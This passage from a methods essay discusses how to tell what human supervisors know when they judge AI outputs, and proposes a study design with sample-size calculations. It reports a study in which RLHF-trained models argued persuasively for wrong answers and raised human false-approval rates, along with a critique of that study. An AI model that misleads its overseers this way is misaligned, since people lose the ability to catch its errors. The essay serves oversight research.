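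## Applying the split when the supervisor is a person

A human supervisor doesn't produce word probabilities that researchers could use to calculate a confidence score. To learn what the person knows, researchers have to ask for an answer, ask how sure the person is, and check the answer against one that someone else has established as correct.

The split also depends on the conditions under which people judge. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, had online workers check whether 1,918 sentences written by Google's Gemini models were accurate. Individual raters were right 75.1% of the time, and the majority verdict on each sentence was right 80.6% of the time. In a later round, when the same pool of raters had more practice, individuals reached 82.7%. A sentence can therefore be supervisor-unknown for one new rater but supervisor-known for a group or a practised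 rater. Anyone who publishes a split should report who the judges were, how long they had and what tools they could use.

A small model scores two fixed responses, so nothing the student writes affects its score. A person usually reads the student's answer, often with an argument for it, and may change their mind. In *Deep Learning–Assisted Diagnosis of Middle Ear Diseases in Otoendoscopy*, clinicians diagnosed ear diseases from images and then saw an AI system's recommendation. Over 1,300 assessments, they corrected 384 of their errors and replaced 46 correct diagnoses with wrong ones, so a third of the assessments changed between right and wrong. Measuring what a person knows before reading the student's answer is therefore different from measuring what they can judge afterwards. The human experiment closest to the four cells measured only what people could judge afterwards.

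### Approval of wrong answers before and after training

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024; ICLR 2025), Wen, Zhong and colleagues asked people to judge a model's outputs on two tasks, before and after reinforcement learning.

The first task used QuALITY, a set of questions about passages of roughly 5,000 tokens. The model chose between two answers and argued for its choice. The judges were 35 fluent English readers, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students. They had three minutes to decide which answer was right and could consult the passage. Three to five people working without a time limit had already settled the correct answer.

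In the second task, the model wrote Python programs for problems from the APPS benchmark. Ten students of computer science or electronic engineering had ten minutes to decide whether each program was correct, and they could run it on their own test cases. A program counted as correct if it passed all of the benchmark's tests, which averaged 34 per problem.

A passage of 5,000 tokens takes most people about a quarter of an hour to read, so a judge working under the time limits may have approved a wrong answer only because they lacked the time to find the relevant lines.

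Wen and colleagues tried two reward models for the questions. One learned from human ratings of answers and arguments for this kind of question, and the other from general preferences on Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare replies from two models. For programming, they rewarded the model for passing the two simplest tests. The table gives the share of wrong outputs that judges accepted (the false-approval rate) and the share of all outputs that they misjudged.

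| Task and reward | False approvals before training | False approvals after | All misjudgements before | All misjudgements after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, task-specific reward | 41.0% | 65.1% | 42.9% | 58.5% |
| Questions, general reward | 46.7% | 70.2% | 40.8% | 48.2% |
| Programs, two simplest tests | 29.6% | 47.9% | 31.3% | 45.7% |

The models' accuracy barely improved. The judges seemed to try at least as hard on programs from the trained model, since they spent slightly longer on them (558 seconds against 540) and wrote slightly more tests. Some of the wrong programs passed every test a judge wrote.

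These rates come from a fairly small sample. Wen and colleagues drew 250 questions for each comparison, and their sampling method implies that both versions of the model were wrong on only about 100 of them. If the judgements were independent, each rise in false approvals would have a 95% margin of error of about 13 points. The rises of 18 to 24 points are probably real, but their size is uncertain.

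### False approvals and the four cells

The false-approval rate is the share of a student's errors that fall in the two supervisor-unknown cells. Students A and B from the first example each made 30 errors. The supervisor would miss 12 of A's and 25 of B's, so their false-approval rates are 40% and 83%.

The false-approval rate doesn't measure what the student knows. Of B's 25 missed errors, 15 were on pairs it could have answered and 10 were on pairs too hard for both models. If those counts were reversed, the rate would still be 83%. Wen and colleagues did not test whether their model knew the answers it got wrong, so the errors in their study can't be divided this way.

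The researchers did have something close to a ceiling model. In a further experiment, they trained models with a reward for correct outputs only, and false approvals rose much less. They could have begun the missing split by checking which of the other model's errors a model trained this way avoided, although on two-choice questions it would also have avoided many by luck.

Wen and colleagues compared false-approval rates only on questions that both versions of the model got wrong, so these rates also exclude every flip. The rate rose from 41.0% to 65.1% on the same questions because the judges found it harder to spot the flaws in the trained model's arguments for wrong answers, not because errors moved to questions the judges didn't understand.

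### Objections to the training setup

In December 2025, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll posted the critique *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* on the forum LessWrong. They had examined the paper's code and rerun part of the experiment. They accept that training on human feedback can give models an incentive to mislead people, but doubt that this experiment shows it happening in a standard pipeline.

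Chandna and colleagues mainly object that the models did not see the full passages during training on QuALITY. The reward models saw none of the passage, so they could reward an argument only for sounding right. The model in training saw only the beginning. When Chandna and colleagues used GPT-4o to check the shortened passages, it classified 86% to 89% of them as lacking the information needed to answer the question. In their rerun with the general reward, the trained model gave the same letter, either A or B, about 98% of the time.

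They then gave both models the full passage, replaced Llama 2 with Llama 3.1, and had the model reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, whereas it had stayed near 50% in the original experiment. When they cut the passages again and kept the other changes, accuracy remained close to chance but no longer fell as the reward rose. The original pattern may therefore depend on the model or prompt as well as the missing text.

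The programming experiment has a milder version of the problem. About a third of the problem descriptions were cut short, and programs were limited to 384 tokens, which may have encouraged dense code that judges found hard to read. Chandna and colleagues didn't retrain the programming model, test the task-specific reward, or repeat any of the human judging.

The original researchers replied that they made the reward models flawed on purpose, to imitate people who don't have time to check a long text. They said they had neither prompted the model to deceive nor rewarded it for doing so, and that common training software also cuts long inputs. This is a reasonable defence of the experiment as a study of flawed rewards, but a less convincing one of the paper's claim to use a standard pipeline, particularly since, according to Chandna and colleagues, the paper doesn't mention the missing text.

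Even if the critique is right, people still approved wrong answers at these rates, but it changes which cells the errors probably belong in. If the model also saw shortened passages when it answered the test questions, it could not have known most of the answers, so most of its errors would be student-unknown. A high false-approval rate would then come from a model that was guessing persuasively rather than one that got questions wrong despite knowing the answers.

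### Dividing judgements by what people say they know

A simple way to find out what people know is to ask them before they see the student's answer. Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati did this in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026), with 125 high-school graduates and problems from an Indian engineering entrance exam. Each participant judged eight AI answers, four of them wrong. Before seeing each answer, they said whether they knew the solution immediately, might find it with more time, or couldn't solve the problem.

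The table compares people who saw only the AI's answer with people who also saw its reasoning trace, the text the AI wrote while working on the problem. "False trust" is the share of approved answers that were wrong.

| Stated beforehand | Accuracy, answer only | False trust, answer only | Accuracy, with trace | False trust, with trace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knows the solution | 80.0% | 29.2% | 63.6% | 33.3% |
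| Might solve it with time | 47.4% | 51.0% | 61.7% | 41.3% |
| Cannot solve it | 46.7% | 54.3% | 58.9% | 43.9% |

With the answer alone, people who said they knew the solution judged far better than the other two groups, which differed little from each other. The trace seems to have helped people who didn't know the solution and hurt those who did. The second result is tentative because the problems were meant to be too hard for the participants, and few would have claimed to know the solution.

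Even in the top row, about three in ten approved answers were wrong. A supervisor's claim to know the answer is useful evidence, but researchers would still have to check it against the correct answer before counting the problem as supervisor-known.

False trust is a poor substitute for the false-approval rate because it depends on how often the AI is right. Participants who saw only the answer approved 54.2% of wrong answers and 60.4% of right ones. Half the answers were wrong, so false trust was 47%. If only a tenth had been wrong and people had judged in the same way, false trust would have been 9%, even though they would have been no better at catching errors.

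Asking for confidence after people have seen the AI's advice works less well. In *Pediatric Autism Diagnosis Accuracy and Confidence*, clinicians were right 62.5% of the time when the AI suggested the correct diagnosis and 40.0% when it didn't, but their confidence did not vary with the AI's accuracy. Participants in *Clinicians' Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes*, most of them nurses, reported trusting incorrect recommendations less but still accepted half of them.

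A supervisor's professional experience doesn't show which cases they know, either. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions from a simulated AI. Wrong suggestions lowered accuracy from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced readers and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones. Experience helped, but researchers who assumed that the very experienced readers knew the answer for every mammogram would have been wrong about many of them.

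Payment can distort stated confidence too. Wen and colleagues paid their programming judges as follows:

| Stated confidence in the verdict | Pay if right | Pay if wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | $9 | $1 |
| 75% | $4 | $2 |
| 50% (unsure) | $2 | $2 |

Wen and colleagues chose their payments to discourage judges from answering "unsure". A judge who is 60% sure of a verdict can expect $5.80 from claiming certainty, $3.20 from saying 75% and $2 from answering "unsure". Anyone who thinks a verdict is more likely right than wrong earns the most, on average, by claiming certainty. Wen and colleagues warn readers not to treat the answers as probabilities, and a threshold of 0.75 on this scale would mean very little.

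A proper scoring rule avoids the problem because judges can expect to earn the most by reporting their true confidence. One such rule pays $8 × (1 − (outcome − confidence)²), where the outcome is 1 for a right verdict and 0 for a wrong one. Stating 100% pays $8 if the verdict is right and nothing if it is wrong, stating 75% pays $7.50 or $3.50, and stating 50% pays $6 either way. A judge who is 75% sure can expect $6.50 from saying so and $6 from stating either 100% or 50%.

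### A design for human judges

These results suggest a way to fill the four cells with a human supervisor:

1. Fix the time limit, the tools and the amount of practice. Have the judges label the training data under those conditions, and keep a separate set of test items.
2. Settle the correct answers to the test items with automatic tests or several experts who have no time limit. One expert is not enough. In *EduPanel* (2026), experts reviewed AI ratings of teaching videos and caught only 44% of the errors that the researchers had planted, while objecting to 10% of the correct ratings.
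3. Ask five judges to answer each test item and state their confidence before they see anything the student wrote, and pay them by a proper scoring rule. Count the item as supervisor-known if at least four are right and their average confidence in the correct answer passes a threshold fixed in advance. On a two-choice question, five people guessing would meet the first condition 19% of the time, which is why the second is needed.
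4. Test the student with a ceiling model or repeated sampling, and give it the same material as the judges. Jain and colleagues sampled their AI 50 times per sentence and used the share of matching verdicts as its confidence. On the 280 sentences where this was 0.62 or lower, the AI was right 60.5% of the time and the majority of human raters 71.3%, so the method found a region where people knew more.
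5. Fill the cells and count the flips in each. Then show the student's wrong answers, with its arguments, to new judges and calculate a false-approval rate for each cell.

The last step separates errors that people miss because they don't know the answer from errors that they accept because of an argument. Zhu, Truong and colleagues (2026) use a similar comparison in *Justified or Just Convincing?*. They had 19 undergraduates judge answers to 40 mathematics problems, some with the AI's justification and some without, and no student saw the same problem both ways. The students were right 83.6% of the time without justifications and 80.9% with them, so the justifications didn't help on average.

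Zhu and colleagues then used language models as judges and examined the errors these judges missed when they saw only the answer. On grade-school mathematics, justifications from an 8-billion-parameter model exposed 72% of these errors after supervised fine-tuning but only 60% after DPO. This suggests preference training can make the same kind of error harder to catch, although the model judges agreed only moderately with the students.

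### How many items the design needs

For a flip rate p measured on n items, the 95% margin of error is about 1.96 × √(p(1 − p) ÷ n). To estimate a rate of 15% to within 3 percentage points, researchers need

n = 0.15 × 0.85 × (1.96 ÷ 0.03)² ≈ 544

or about 550 items. All of them must be in the student-known, supervisor-unknown cell, and the reference student must get them right.

In the 4,000-input example, 800 inputs (20%) meet both conditions. At that rate, people would have to judge about 2,750 items to find 550 that do. If five judges each spent three minutes on every item, this would take nearly 690 hours of work, compared with 150 hours for the whole of Wen and colleagues' study.

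Testing the models first cuts the judging time by more than half. In the example, the reference student correctly answers 1,680 student-known inputs, and 800 of these, or 48%, are supervisor-unknown. If judges see only inputs that pass both model tests, about 1,150 items are enough, which takes roughly 290 hours. The researchers lose the two student-unknown cells, but they can still compare flip rates on student-known inputs that the supervisor does and doesn't know.

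The researchers can save more judging time by choosing items according to whether the student flipped on them. Of the 1,680 inputs, 140 are flips. Judges could assess all 140 and a random 400 of the other 1,540, without being told which are which, and the researchers would count each of the 400 as 3.85 items. This would give a margin of about 2.8 points from 540 judged items, which would take 135 hours. But another student will flip on different items, so each new student or random seed needs more judging. The researchers can reuse verdicts on a plain random sample for every student, because the judges gave them before seeing any student's output.

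Language models could also do some of the rating. *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges* (Kim, 2026) proposes having a model rate every item and people rate a subsample, with more human ratings for the kinds of item where the model predicts people's ratings poorly. The human ratings are then used to correct the model's, which matters here because a model judge may not share people's blind spots.

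All of these figures assume that the items are independent, but questions about the same passage are often correlated, since a judge who misunderstands the passage may get several of them wrong. With m questions per passage and a correlation of ρ between their results, the required number of items is multiplied by 1 + (m − 1)ρ. Five questions per passage and a correlation of 0.1 would raise the number required in the cell from 544 to about 760. Using one question per passage avoids this increase, but judges then have more to read for each verdict.
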